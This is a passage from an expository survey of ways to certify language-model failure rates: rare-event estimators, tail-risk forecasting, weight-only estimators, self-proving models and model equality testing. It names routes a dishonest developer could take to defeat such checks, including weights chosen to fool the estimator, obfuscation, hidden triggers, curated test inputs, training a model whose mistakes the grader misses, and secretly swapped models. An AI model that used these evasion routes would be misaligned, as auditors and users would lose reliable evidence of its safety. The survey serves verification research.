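Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages. An event with probability one in ten million might take seven stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, records the fraction kept, and replaces the others with variations on the survivors. The estimate is the product of these fractions. The activations come from a fitted distribution, so the estimate is biased if real activations follow a different one. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized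 about equally, the method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. The decomposition could do better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tends to overestimate. A verifier should prefer overestimates, since a developer seeking a certificate benefits from low estimates.

Later work studied harmful answers, a less artificial failure than outputting a single token. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

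A user may also want to know about queries that nobody has tested. If one query in 10,000 has a risk above some threshold, then 10,000 independent queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query. This calculation requires knowing how common the risky queries are. Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extrapolate from the queries they tested.

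Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already tested such extrapolation on a large scale. For each query they calculated the probability of a specified harmful output, even when the model almost never produced it. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

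Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest scores in sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler statistical model.

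They assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Even if the distribution doesn't change, the trend can miss a separate cause of failure. For example, if a hidden trigger is absent from the test set, the ten highest scores won't reflect it.

### Estimating from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since developed estimators that run no inputs through the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with standard Gaussian inputs. These networks alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. For each layer, the algorithm uses the previous layer's statistics to calculate the neurons' means and covariances, along with higher-order quantities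 that measure departures from a Gaussian. The estimate is the mean at the last layer.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed network depth and a small enough target error, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor roughly equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100 for some amounts of computation. Its advantage also grew for rarer events, which matter most for failure rates.

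However, the theorem bounds the error averaged over networks with random weights. A trained network isn't random, and a dishonest developer could look for weights on which the estimator is badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, states the broader conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well on random instances as sampling does. For trained models, the estimator would also need "advice" about the structure that training has created. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of such structure.

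A verifier who sees only the finished weights faces another problem, because the developer might have obfuscated the model before committing to it. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can obfuscate an ordinary program, including a neural network, and inspecting an obfuscated model's weights would be no better than running the model. ARC proposes monitoring training and recording each structure as it forms. A verifier would then need reliable evidence about the whole training process, which a hash of the final weights doesn't provide.

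### Proving each answer instead

For some tasks, the verifier can check every answer and doesn't need an estimate of how often the model is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed verifier interactively checks each of the trained model's answers.

For example, a model might output 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides the left side of the equation, so it must divide 21 and can't be larger than 21.

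Soundness holds for every input and every model, so nobody has to specify an input distribution or run millions of tests. If the model can't produce a valid proof, the user gets no answer. The verifier can use a few hundred runs to measure how often this happens. A rate of 1% may be acceptable because a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one.

This approach requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a practical way to prove that an answer meets it. Both exist for many mathematical problems and for programs with formal specifications, but not for the claim that a piece of medical advice is safe. A person could act as the verifier, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that people make mistakes, while the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly. If some bad arguments can persuade the person, soundness depends on how well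 the model can find them.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

A certificate for a committed model is of little use if the provider runs a different one. South and colleagues suggest that users or auditors challenge the provider to prove that a past answer came from the committed weights. If 1% of answers come from another model, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing this.

An auditor can also test the service without the provider's cooperation. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a distribution-testing problem. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. Gao and colleagues also released a dataset of one million answers from five models for developing such tests, including answers from commercial services, watermarked versions, and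 versions that store the weights less precisely to save money.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow" providers, which resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a provider is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

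Passing the test is also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the audited model has a certified failure rate of at most one in a million, but the provider uses an unsafe model for one request in 10,000. No test that uses 1,000 samples would become more than ten percentage points more likely to reject as a result, yet the service's failure rate could be about 100 times the certified limit.

### Who defines the inputs and the failures?

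A proof about the committed circuit remains valid even if the input generator is badly written, so a developer who writes the generator can leave out the prompts on which the model fails. South and colleagues accept this limit, saying that a certificate is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

Nobody can write down the true distribution of future requests. ARC's overview describes the relevant distribution as something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", which people know only through examples. A developer could commit to a log of past requests with a hash tree and use public randomness to choose the tests. The certificate would cover past use, and someone independent would have to confirm that the log was genuine and complete.

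If several parties disagree about the distribution, each can supply its own generator. With ten parties, the test can pick one of the ten generators at random for each run. If the failure rate on this mixture is at most ε, it is at most 10ε on each party's own distribution. Ten times as many runs therefore give every party the bound it wanted.

Wu and Hilton suggest going further and using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use. Sampling can't support this, because some real prompts might be 10,000 times as common in use as in the wide distribution. Bounding the failure rate in real use at one in a million would then take 30 billion runs without a failure.

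The definition of failure must also be a program, because the proof has to cover it. Wu and Hilton show how to turn a vague idea such as "writes buggy code" into a program that asks GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and counts a "yes" as a failure. This makes the failure rate well defined, but the developer certifies only how often GPT-4 reports a bug. A developer who knows the grader can train a model whose mistakes the grader misses.

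Several parties can each supply a grader, and a run counts as a failure if any grader flags it. The bound on the failure rate then applies to every party's definition of failure at once, although the false alarms also add up. ARC's researchers would also need a mathematical definition of good behavior, even if their estimators worked. The overview calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.
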